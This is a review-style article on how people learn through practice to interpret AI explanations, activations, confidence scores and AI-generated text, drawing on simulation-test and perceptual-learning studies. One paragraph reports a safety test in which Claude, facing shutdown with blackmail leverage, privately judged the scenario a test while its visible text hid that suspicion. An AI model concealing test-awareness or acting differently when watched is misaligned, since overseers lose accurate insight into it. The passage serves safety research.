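# How people learn to read the internals and outputs of AI systems through practice

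## What do people try to read in an AI system, and how is their skill measured?

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions that get their settings from training on data. Nobody writes down the steps by which a network turns a photograph into the word "dog" or a question into a paragraph of text. People who want to know why a system gave an answer, or whether to believe it, therefore rely on numbers from inside the network, pictures and scores that other software computes from those numbers, and text that the system itself produces. Most of this material comes from two research fields. Explainable AI produces explanations of decisions, usually for the people who use a system, and mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computation inside the network. Much of the material is hard to read at first, and researchers run experiments to measure how much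 people improve with practice.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued that explanation is needed when people cannot state a system's goal completely. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or write a formula for fairness that covers every kind of bias, so someone has to look at how the system reaches its decisions. Explanation is unnecessary, they argued, where errors have no serious consequences or where engineers have studied the problem thoroughly. They gave postal-code sorting as an example of software that runs without human intervention.

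### What an activation is

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight fixed during training, then adds up the results. In a common design, the unit outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the unit's activation for that input. For example, if a unit receives 0.5 and 2.0, with weights of 1.2 and −0.1, its activation is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

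The 0.4 has no label or unit. A large network produces thousands of such numbers for every word or image, and a printout of them looks the same whether the input was a recipe or a threat. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, explained in its 2024 post *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* that each concept involves many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Someone who worked out one thing that activates a neuron would therefore still not know what its activation means the next time.

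### What people look at instead

Researchers therefore convert activations and outputs into readouts, a word that covers anything a person sees about a model's workings or its certainty.

The best-known readout is the heatmap. A feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to a decision, and a heatmap shows those scores as colors laid over the input, though they can also appear as numbers. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses a film review that a small neural network classified as positive: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." LIME is an attribution method that fits a simple weighted sum to the network's behavior on variations of the input. It gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a weight of −0.23 to "sucks". A reader can conclude that the positive words outweighed "sucks" in the network's decision.

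People usually interpret a single unit of an image network by looking at a set of pictures. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) collected the photographs that most activated each unit of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. For some units, these photographs reliably show curves in one orientation. The researchers also used feature visualization, in which software adjusts an image until the unit responds strongly. Everything in the resulting image is there because it raised the activation, so the image is evidence of what causes the unit to respond. Photographs show what activates the unit in practice, and they can reveal unexpected triggers. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so no single label fits it.

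In language models, researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for something in the input. In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of them from Claude 3 Sonnet. One is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and on a picture of the bridge. Someone interpreting a feature sees passages with the words where it is active highlighted, and has to work out what those words have in common.

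People also read confidence scores, such as the 90% a bank's system might attach to a payment it flags as fraudulent. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) use fraud detection to argue in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that a bare yes or no is inadequate, because people need to know the factors behind the flag and the confidence of the prediction. The 90% is useful only if about nine in ten such flags are correct. Researchers call this match between stated confidence and actual success calibration.

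The last kind of readout is written reasoning, the steps a language model writes out before or alongside its answer. Because it is in ordinary language, people can easily overestimate how much it reveals. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a safety test in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and also finds compromising information about the engineer. In one transcript, Claude does not resort to blackmail, and its text contains no hint that the scenario might be a test. But a tool that converts activations into short descriptions produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." In a different test, on destructive actions during coding, 16% of the time the tool's descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test, although Claude's own text never mentioned one.

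### When the reader gets the model wrong

A person who misjudges a model after studying a readout may have had a bad readout or failed to use a good one. Training the reader can't correct a false explanation, so the two problems need different remedies.

Correctness, which many researchers call faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what drove the model's decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) urges researchers to keep it apart from the other qualities that people want in an explanation. Anthropic's activation descriptions show why. They can contain plain errors, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge: for a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a particular king whom the text never mentions. A careful reader who believed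 it would go wrong through no lack of skill. (The researchers advise looking for recurring themes and not relying on single claims.)

Measuring how much of the error comes from the reader requires an explanation that is known to be correct. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created such explanations for *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by inventing both the data and the "AI". Each item was a jagged curve of 200 points that contained either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B), hidden among random wiggles of similar size. A heatmap marked the region that mattered. Of the 200 participants, 51 saw heatmaps that covered exactly the right region, and they predicted the class correctly 69% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. Some scored high while others stayed near chance. A perfect score may have been impossible, because the wiggles made a few items ambiguous and the researchers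 added some noise to the heatmaps to make them realistic. Even so, many participants clearly could not use the information the heatmaps gave them.

Experts in other fields can fail in the same way. Paterakis and colleagues describe engineers who give clinicians or energy traders a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model. The clinicians and traders want to know what would happen if they changed one of those variables, which the list does not show. They may draw a wrong conclusion from a technically sound output.

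### The tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the two simulation tests that later experiments build on. In one of them, forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The prediction is right if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong. For example, if the model classifies a hostile review as positive, the right prediction is "positive".

A high score shows that a person can predict the model's behavior on inputs of that kind, but not that they know the reason for it. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted accurately and then described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. An explanation shown next to the test item can also give away the answer, as a LIME display normally does by including the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore gave people 16 explained examples to study, then tested them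 on different items without explanations or a chance to look back. Baer and colleagues left the heatmap on the screen during the test, but it only marked where to look, and people still had to judge whether the marked area was a peak or a valley.

The term "counterfactual simulation" has two meanings, both concerning altered inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim meant that a person says what would have to change for the model to give a desired output. Hase and Bansal reversed the task because that made it easier to run at scale. They showed people an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, then asked them to predict the model's output for the edited version. Later studies such as *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) ask for the same kind of prediction, and this second meaning is more useful for comparing experiments.

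This test comes closer to measuring whether a person knows what the decision depends on, but its items can be unnatural. Hase and Bansal's software changed the film review above to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", which no reviewer would write. Predictions can also go wrong when the model's knowledge differs from the person's. Suppose a model explains an answer by saying that omnivores can use chopsticks. People will expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can, since pigs are omnivores. But if the model does not class pigs as omnivores, it may answer "no" without contradicting its explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* tells its annotators to fill such gaps with human knowledge, because probing the model's knowledge each time would take too long. A wrong guess can therefore result from missing information that the explanation could not have supplied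 and the reader could not have worked out.

Both tests have people do simplified tasks, whereas purely computational scores of explanation quality involve no people. The tests cost less than a trial with doctors and patients, but success in them does not guarantee better decisions at work. Baer and colleagues treat success as a minimum requirement, because an explanation that cannot support prediction under controlled conditions is unlikely to help elsewhere.

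Other measures are closer to what users need. A researcher can ask people to predict which inputs the model will get wrong. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) summarizes an earlier experiment that asked people to predict both the failures and the responses of a model that answers questions about images. This skill would be valuable to anyone who supervises such a system. But if people see the model's answer before they predict, someone who knows the subject can spot an error without knowing anything about the model.

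Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting it when it is wrong. Reliance measures how a readout affects people's decisions, but it is a weaker measure of understanding, since people may reject a bad answer because they know it is wrong or because they distrust computers in general.

Self-rated understanding is the easiest measure to collect. Hase and Bansal had people rate, from 1 to 7, whether an explanation showed why the system decided as it did. These ratings record how clear an explanation feels, and in their experiment they did not predict who would get the simulation items right. They are useful for learning what people will tolerate or believe, but they cannot replace a test.

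### Solving the task and predicting the model

Simulation tests are flawed because a person can score well without any insight into the model. If a model is right on 93 of 100 items, a person who does the task perfectly but ignores the readout will match the model on those 93 items. Even a person who gets only 90% of a two-way task right, with mistakes unrelated to the model's, will match it about 84% of the time (0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.07).

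Insight into the model barely raises the score on such a set. If the perfect solver learned to predict 40% of the model's errors, the score would rise from 93% to about 96%. A test of 32 items, the longest that Hase and Bansal gave, would include only about two errors.

To keep people from scoring well just by knowing the true answers, researchers can choose items so that the model is right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A person who always gives the true answer then scores 50%, and one who also foresees 40% of the model's errors scores 70%. Hase and Bansal balanced their items this way and checked beforehand that participants understood the split. Their two networks were right on about 81% of film reviews and 83% of income records, so without the balancing, a person could have reached those scores by giving the true answers.

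Balancing is not enough by itself. Hase and Bansal's participants scored about 70% in the forward test before they had seen any explanations, though they had studied 16 examples of the model's answers, which may account for some of this. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found something similar with language models in place of people. On balanced sets from several datasets, a language model given only the task description and class names scored above 70%, so it must have predicted at least 40% of the errors of the model it was predicting. Some items probably mislead people and models alike, leading them to the same wrong answers.

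Studies therefore need a baseline, which is how well people predict the model without the readout. Hase and Bansal tested the same people before and after they saw explanations, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses two phases. A before-and-after design leaves some doubt because people see the same examples and test items again in the second round, which may itself improve their predictions. A separate group that gets the second look without the explanations would show whether it does. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by using invented curves that nobody had prior knowledge of, so chance could serve as the baseline.

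The same arithmetic applies to the other behavioral measures. A person who accepts everything the 93% model produces makes the right decision 93 times in 100, but overrelies on the model the seven times it is wrong. A person who predicts that it will never fail is also right 93 times. Researchers therefore have to report results separately for the model's right and wrong answers. A balanced set shows what people know about the model, but not how well they would do in ordinary use, where errors are rare and attention drifts.

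### What it means to have learned

Claims that people "learned" to read a readout can refer to four different achievements.

Improvement during practice is the easiest measure of skill to obtain. Baer and colleagues gave participants 20 training trials with feedback after each. When the heatmaps were fully correct, the group's average accuracy was reliably above chance by the seventh trial. In general, though, accuracy may rise partly because people get used to the screen or, where items repeat, remember particular ones.

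Performance on new items without feedback is better evidence that people have learned a rule. Baer and colleagues' main result comes from 20 further trials of this kind.

Retention after a delay has to be measured separately. Half of their participants finished the whole session in little more than 12 minutes, and a skill present at the end of such a short session may be gone a week later. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants had trouble remembering what they had noticed even from one phase of the experiment to the next.

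The most demanding test is whether people's skill transfers to another model, which matters in practice because developers often replace their models. Someone may have learned that one film-review network gives an insult less weight when a compliment follows, but the network that replaces it may not do this. To test for transfer, a researcher has to train people on one model, test them on another that behaves differently, and compare their results with those of people who had no training.

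## How does practice teach people to see patterns they could not see before?

Perceptual learning is a lasting improvement in what a person can perceive that comes from practice or exposure. In 1858 the German physiologist Alfred Wilhelm Volkmann measured how people got better at telling apart two simultaneous touches on the skin, and in 1897 the American psychologists Bryan and Harter studied how telegraph operators learned to understand messages in code. Some researchers still use very simple stimuli, such as tilted lines, while others study what experts look at in their work, such as X-rays. The X-ray studies are closer to reading a heatmap or a list of features, because in both cases the learner faces a complicated display and nobody can fully state the rule for reading it.

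### What changes in the learner

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues gave 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. In each pair, a person had written one passage, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o had written the other as a continuation of the same source text. Participants had to pick the human one. A random half learned the right answer after every pair, and the others saw only their overall results at the end. Nobody told either group what to look for.

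The learner first has to find a cue that separates the two categories. In one pair, the model's passage is about a mushroom expert who says, in Czech, "I love mushrooms. I love their smell, their shape, their colors," and continues like this for several sentences. The cue might be the repetition, the subject or the tone, and the learner can only tell which by seeing more pairs.

Learners also have to stop using cues that don't help. Many participants seem to have assumed that the human passage would be easier to read. In the group without feedback, the odds of a right answer were nearly eight times as high when the passage a participant found more readable was the human one. In the feedback group they were 3.4 times as high, so those participants still relied on readability, but less. The group without feedback also did better when the model's passage was more "static" (heavy on nouns and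 light on verbs), probably because they expected AI to write that way.

Finally, recognition becomes faster. A beginner checks one possible cue after another, whereas an experienced reader gets an impression almost at once. (Speed is a weak sign of learning by itself, since people also get used to the buttons.)

With feedback, participants chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% without it. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each additional pair, while the other group's odds did not reliably change. The two groups were equally confident on average, but people without feedback did worst when they were most certain, choosing wrongly more than half the time at the top of the confidence scale. A few of them were wrong so consistently that they had probably noticed a real difference but reversed the labels. The experiment took place in one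 sitting with text from one model, so it shows that people improved during practice but not whether the improvement lasted.

### What feedback, examples and difficulty contribute

People can learn some patterns without feedback. After they watch a long stream of shapes or scenes, the sequences that recurred in it seem familiar to them, even though nobody asked them to look for any. Feedback seems to matter most when people start with a wrong idea, as many of the Czech participants did, because exposure alone gives them no reason to drop it.

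Varied examples keep learners from memorizing particular items. Someone who sees the same ten X-rays repeatedly can memorize ten answers without learning to read X-rays. Contrasting pairs help by keeping irrelevant features the same. Both Czech passages continued the same source text, so readers could not use the subject to tell them apart. But pairs are not always the best lesson. Milička and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people received a list of useful cues, a set of labeled examples with explanations, or labeled pairs to compare. Scores rose after all three lessons, but only the gain from the labeled examples with explanations was statistically reliable.

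Researchers usually advise starting with easy cases and moving on to harder ones. An easy case makes the cue obvious, so the learner knows what to look for when it is faint. An exaggerated example, such as a caricature of a face, can also make the cue obvious.

There is less agreement about what happens in the brain. Some researchers believe that practice changes the perceptual system itself. They cite brain scans that show changes in early visual areas after training, and they note that a trained skill often fails to carry over to slightly different stimuli. Another theory is that the senses already register the relevant difference, and practice teaches the brain to give it more weight when making a decision. Computer models that only adjust such weights can reproduce the slow improvement seen in people. It is unclear whether one theory can explain learning with both simple lines and complex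 images. In real tasks, the learner may also have worked out a rule that they could put into words. A teacher can explain such a rule in a minute, while a change in perception takes practice to develop and perhaps to maintain.

### The gist of a mammogram

Radiologists who see a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, for half a second can tell normal from abnormal at better than chance. They can do this to some extent even with images that contain no visible lesion, such as those of the breast opposite the tumor or those taken years before the tumor appeared. Perception researchers call this quick overall impression the "gist" of an image. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) tried to teach people with no medical training to perceive it.

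Nineteen people started and 15 finished. Each completed nine online training sessions of 720 mammograms each, over several weeks at most. They rated every image from 0 (normal) to 100 (abnormal) and then learned whether it was normal or abnormal. Nobody pointed out a lesion or named a feature to look for. They rated the same 200 test images without feedback before training, right after it, and again 7 to 10 days later, seeing each image for half a second.

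The researchers scored participants with d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two categories apart from a general tendency to answer "abnormal". The calculation uses the hit rate, which is the share of abnormal images that a person calls abnormal, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of normal images that the person calls abnormal. It converts each rate to a position on a standard bell curve, its z-score, and takes the difference:

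d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct for a person who favors neither answer and sees equal numbers of both kinds of example.

Average d′ was 0.274 before training, 0.378 after it and 0.255 at the final test, or roughly 55%, 57% and 55% correct on the same conversion. Twelve of the 15 people improved between the first two tests, but the differences across the three tests were not statistically significant (p = 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05).

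The evidence of learning therefore comes from a subgroup. The scores of nine participants, whom Raat and colleagues call learners, tended to rise over the nine training sessions, while the other six participants' scores tended to fall. The learners' d′ rose by 0.209 from the first test to the second, a reliable gain. On images without visible lesions they reached 0.57, close to the 0.59 that an earlier study found for radiologists looking at the breast opposite a tumor. The learners scored above chance on such images before training, so they may already have had some sensitivity.

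Selecting the people who improved in training and then reporting that they improved on a test can make chance variation look like learning. Raat and colleagues checked for this by simulating 1,000 groups of people who guessed at random and splitting each group in the same way. The simulated "learners" showed no gain. But the second test took place in the same sitting as the last training session, so a real participant who was more alert that day could have counted as a learner and also done well on the test. The study had no untrained comparison group. Familiarity with the 200 test images is an unlikely explanation for the gain, because scores fell at the third test, when the images were most familiar.

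Training had a clearer effect on people's willingness to call an image abnormal than on their skill. Fourteen of the 15 participants became more willing to do so, which may partly be because they learned that most training images (60%) were abnormal. The group's probability of rating a random abnormal image higher than a random normal one barely changed, from 0.582 to 0.589. Raat and colleagues give this measure less weight because they had told participants to treat a rating of 50 as the dividing line between normal and abnormal.

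About a week later, the learners had kept only roughly a third of their gain, too little to distinguish from no gain. Raat and colleagues take this as a sign that training had tuned the learners' perception, because people would have remembered a simple rule. They also note that radiologists' skill at judging gist correlates with the number of cases they read per year, not with their years of experience. That fits the idea that the skill needs regular practice, although a gain this small could also disappear through ordinary variation in test scores.

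Difficulty probably held back the participants in the gist training. In a 2020 experiment by Hegdé, which Raat and colleagues discuss, untrained people reached a d′ of 2.5 after about 600 mammograms, but those images had large, obvious lesions and people could look as long as they liked. In the gist training, the software cut the maximum viewing time whenever d′ for a block of images exceeded 0.2, or about 54% correct, so the task got harder when people were hardly doing better than guessing.

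### A short lesson in cloned voices

In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a much shorter lesson and recorded brain activity as well as answers. Thirty Mandarin speakers judged whether each of 297 sentences came from a person or from software that cloned the person's voice. They then listened for about 12 minutes to nine stories labeled "human" or "AI", and afterwards judged 297 new sentences. They gave no answers during the lesson, so they received no feedback. The cloned voices differed from the human ones in a way listeners could learn, with weaker fluctuations in loudness at rates of roughly 5 to 12 per second.

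The listeners' d′ for telling human speech from the clones rose from 0.38 to 0.54, or from about 58% to 61% correct using the conversion above. They improved most on the cruder clones (0.51 to 0.76) and least on the clones the researchers had tuned to each speaker (0.27 to 0.34). The overall gain was not significant (p = 0.057), and Yang and colleagues conclude that the lesson did little for detection. Still, the gain was no smaller than the whole-group gain in the mammogram study, which took nine sessions. The listeners also became more inclined to answer "AI", possibly because two-thirds of the labeled stories were AI-generated, as the researchers point out.

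Scalp electrodes gave a different result. Yang and colleagues estimated how closely brain activity followed the rise and fall of loudness in each sentence. This measure did not differ between human and cloned voices before the lesson, but after the lesson it differed at delays of about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. They conclude that hearing adapts quickly to the distinction, before people can use it in their judgments.

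The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Two other analyses of the same recordings found no difference between the voices, before or after the lesson. The researchers also tested each session separately. A difference that was significant only in the second session may have been nearly as large in the first, so showing a change would require comparing the sessions directly. And because every listener had the lesson, any change might have come from hearing the first 297 sentences instead. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, dealt with this problem by randomly choosing half of their listeners to hear five labeled fakes before the test and giving the others an unrelated task about the uses of synthetic speech.

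### Skill from ordinary use

Some people see far more AI output at work than any experiment provides. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge English nonfiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half from language models. Four people who did not use language models for writing labeled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. Five people who often used such models for writing and editing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged only 3% or 4% of the human ones. These five received no training or feedback, and their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles.

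Russell and colleagues selected these five people for their skill, so their results don't show that heavy use makes people experts. One of them had stood out in a first trial. The researchers then recruited ten more people with similar habits and backgrounds, and only four of the ten passed the entry tests. The first round served as one of those tests, so the selection inflates its scores. The later rounds used new articles and are a fairer measure.

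Milička and colleagues found no link between accuracy and how often their participants used AI. The kind of use may explain the disagreement. One of the four weak judges in Russell and colleagues' study also used language models daily, though not for writing. An editor who cleans up a model's drafts reads them closely and knows where they came from, so the work provides a steady supply of labeled examples. A survey question about how often someone uses AI would not distinguish this kind of use from others.

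The successful judges also knew particular words that the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the weak ones treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. The human articles contained more grammatical errors than the AI articles, but the weak judges expected fewer.

Cues that work on some models can fail on others. In the first three rounds, when the AI articles came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the five experts caught between 87% and 100% of them. The researchers then switched to OpenAI's o1-pro, and this expert caught 17%. After the researchers instructed o1-pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, the expert caught none. The expert had taken contractions and slang as proof of a human author, and o1-pro used both. The other four experts mostly stayed accurate, partly because they relied on different cues. All of these models date from 2024, and later ones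 may not overuse the same words.

### Patterns that a model found first

In the experiments so far, someone already knew what distinguished the categories, or at least which category each item belonged to. Learning from a model is harder when the model relies on a pattern that no one has described.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for ideas that human players lack. They represented each concept as a list of numbers v, with one entry for each activation in a layer. Many lists could fit the same concept, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values (‖v‖₁). This sets most entries to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. They also used AlphaZero's search through future moves, so a concept could cover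 a plan of several moves.

The researchers then kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and if another AI system that lacked the concept could learn it from examples and use it. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and continue their attack on the king's side, but AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare a regrouping on the other side of the board.

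Four of the world's top grandmasters tried puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and afterwards found its moves more often than before. Their comments suggested that they understood the plans. The researchers had not put the concepts into words and relied on the players to generalize from examples. Because the study only compared four players with their own earlier performance, it cannot show how large the effect is or how much of it came from practice with puzzles in general. The players had also spent a lifetime learning to see patterns in chess, and few readers of AI systems have comparable training in their own field. Still, the result suggests that people can learn a pattern taken from a network's activations.

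The scoring here was a form of forward simulation, since the right answer was whatever AlphaZero would play. In chess, a grandmaster who doubts the move can also work through the position to check whether it is sound.

Photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye, are a less settled case. In 2018 a neural network could tell a person's sex from such a photograph very accurately, which surprised eye doctors. One paper proposed features that people could use to make the same judgment. In response, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues cautioned in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the network's result. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) then supported it. Its model, trained on 84,743 photographs, was right about 87% of the time on similar photographs and 79% of the time on 252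 photographs from a different eye clinic. Clinicians at the time knew of no distinct differences between male and female retinas.

According to *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, heatmaps did not reveal which features mattered in the 2018 network. A heatmap can show which part of an image a network uses, but a person also has to know what to look for there. The 2021 work found a clue about location, since accuracy on the outside photographs was 85% for healthy eyes and 69% for eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision. Because medical records state each patient's sex, a teacher could drill people on photographs and right answers, as in the mammogram study, without first discovering what the model uses.

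### A stable signal and a true answer

Breast cancer leaves similar traces in many patients, and GPT-4o overused the same words across many articles, so a cue learned from earlier examples still worked on later ones. In each case, somebody also knew the right answer, from a diagnosis, a recording session or a byline, and could use it to correct the learners or at least to find out who had learned.

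Readouts of AI systems have these properties only for some questions. When people try to predict a model's output, its actual output is always the right answer, so researchers can give as much feedback as they like. The curves invented by Baer and colleagues also had a fixed signal.

There is usually no answer key for why a model made a decision or what one of its features represents. A feature's label is a researcher's best guess, so feedback based on it may only train people to agree with the researcher. Feedback can also be inconsistent. Someone studying the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars could decide that it detects cats, be right for a dozen pictures, and then see it respond to a car. People can check confidence scores against outcomes, but a single outcome can't show whether a score of 90% was right.

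People who study such readouts with nothing to check them against are in much the same position as the Czech participants who got no feedback. Those participants did not improve, and they were wrong most often when they felt most certain.

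## Do people who practise with explanations learn to predict the model?

People who practice predicting a model can get the same clear feedback that helped the Czech readers recognize GPT-4o's prose. In most of the main experiments, people who studied explanations did not reliably predict the model better than people who studied similar examples without them, even though explanations ought to speed up learning by showing what the model used. The clearest exception is a task in which the explanations revealed one simple rule.

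### The standard design

In these experiments, people first study inputs together with the model's outputs and explanations. They then predict the model's outputs for new inputs, with the explanations hidden. Most of the experiments include a baseline without explanations.

In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions for the same new inputs. The change in their score is the estimated effect of the explanations.

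Colin, Fel and colleagues (*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, 2021) criticized this procedure for letting practice raise the second score and for showing participants the true labels. Participants didn't need the labels to predict the model, and seeing them could bias their predictions. Practice would make explanations look more useful than they are, so it can't explain why Hase and Bansal mostly found no gain. Colin and colleagues instead put each person in a single group. One group saw no explanations, and another saw heatmaps that marked whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the model. If any colorful overlay makes people pay more attention, the second group would benefit too.

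They measured usefulness as a ratio:

usefulness = accuracy after training with explanations ÷ accuracy after training without them

A value of 1 means the explanations added nothing. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 75% to 90% both give 1.2.

### Film reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Besides the small film-review network, they used one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw one kind of explanation at a time:

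- LIME, which gives each word or variable a weight.
- Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output, such as the presence of a certain word.
- A prototype, which is the most similar example the model has stored.
- A decision boundary, which is a series of small edits that would change the output.
- A combination of all four.

LIME raised accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. Prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, from an average of 63%. No method reliably helped with film reviews, where the estimated changes ranged from −1.9 to +3.8 points. With 20 overlapping comparisons, about one would pass the usual significance threshold by chance, so two successes are modest evidence.

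In one example, the explanations did not reliably help people predict how an edit would change the output. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Software changed this to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the output became negative. Only 7 of 13 answers predicted the change, even though people could see an explanation of the original output. Anchor's explanation was that "bittersweet" was enough for a positive output, which didn't cover sentences without that word. LIME had given tiny weights to all three changed words, so a careful reader would have expected the output to stay the same.

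People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to which ones worked. The combined explanations received some of the highest ratings but brought no clear benefit. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a right answer. That range includes zero, but Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they have not ruled out an association.

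In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 crowdworkers 60 film reviews each. In 40 of the reviews, highlights marked the words that supposedly mattered to the model. The workers then predicted the model's output on the other 20 without highlights. The researchers balanced the set so that the model was right half the time. The group shown words chosen by LIME scored 68%, the group shown words chosen by attention (the weight the network gives each word when combining them) scored 69%, and the group shown randomly chosen words scored 75%.

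The control group saw random highlights, and nobody studied the reviews without highlights, so the experiment can compare real highlights with random ones but can't show whether highlights are better than none. It also doesn't show that random highlights help, because scores varied so much within each group that no difference between groups was statistically significant.

### Letting people edit the input

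A fixed set of examples may teach badly because learners can't test their hunches. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* let people test theirs on models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants guessed the model's output, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence in that output, and saw the confidence change as they typed. During training, they also saw highlights on the words that mattered. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, or about 225 over 30 reviews, and saw the model's response to each.

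One model was linear, meaning it gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. The highlights came directly from those weights, so they were correct. Even so, people who saw them correctly predicted the model's output 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who did not. The other model was BERT, a neural network for language that Google released in 2018. People without explanations correctly predicted its output 57% of the time, and the groups with explanations scored between 56% and 61%, with no reliable differences.

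These scores combine guesses from the training and test phases, so early guesses, made before people had learned much, could hide a late improvement. But the scores make a large overall gain unlikely. For the linear model, the plausible range for the effect was from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7.

The editing task gave a different result. Some participants practiced with BERT while seeing highlights and a list of 20 telltale words for each class. The words came from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. In the test phase, without the highlights or the list, these participants lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 23.6 points and changed its output on 32% of reviews, compared with 9.2 points and 12% for people who practiced without explanations. Practicing with LIME explanations brought no such benefit. When participants practiced with the linear model instead of BERT, seeing highlights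 in training helped them lower its confidence by about 3 more points in the test, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this difference is statistically significant.

The participants who had seen the telltale words were no better than the control group at predicting BERT's output. Predicting the output requires different knowledge from editing a review to lower the model's confidence. Someone who remembers that "family" counts toward "fake" can lower the confidence by deleting that word, but to predict the output they would have to weigh it against everything else in the review. A prediction test can therefore miss partial knowledge that would be useful, for instance, to someone trying to fool the model.

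### Heatmaps on photographs

Colin and colleagues tested 1,150 people on three tasks with photographs. In each of three rounds, participants studied five examples and then predicted the model's output on seven new images shown without heatmaps. They could look back at earlier examples instead of relying on memory.

In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, rather than the animal. Half of the images in the task were ones it misclassified. By the third round, people who had trained without heatmaps predicted the network's output 62.9% of the time. People who had trained with Grad-CAM, a method that marks broad regions of an image, scored 84.1%, a usefulness of 1.34. Irrelevant heatmaps did not help (61.4%), so the gain came from what the Grad-CAM heatmaps showed.

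In the second task, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. By the third round, people without heatmaps reached 78.6% accuracy, while people using one of the three methods that reliably helped reached between 82% and 86%. One of those three, a simple method called Saliency, had been among the least useful in the husky task, so no single method was best for every task.

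The third task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, and the network was again wrong on half of them. None of the six heatmap methods helped. Colin and colleagues blame the limitation seen with the retinal photographs, that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. Snow behind a husky is easy to recognize once a heatmap marks it, but if a heatmap marks a fox's ear, the reader still doesn't know whether its shape, color or size matters, and the two species' ears look much alike. They used software to measure how similar the marked regions looked in the two classes, and found that heatmaps were less useful when the regions were more similar. This explanation is plausible, but the three tasks also differed in other ways.

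They also checked whether a common measure of correctness could identify the useful heatmaps. Software removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and records how far the model's score falls. If the heatmap is correct, the score should fall a lot. The measure did not predict which methods helped people, and some of the least useful methods did very well on it. But this comparison involved only six methods, and only two tasks in which any of them helped. Other researchers have also criticized such measures because the result depends on what replaces the removed pixels. The finding is a reason to doubt the measure, but it doesn't show that correctness is unimportant. Researchers can test that better by varying correctness directly.

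### When the explanation stays on the screen

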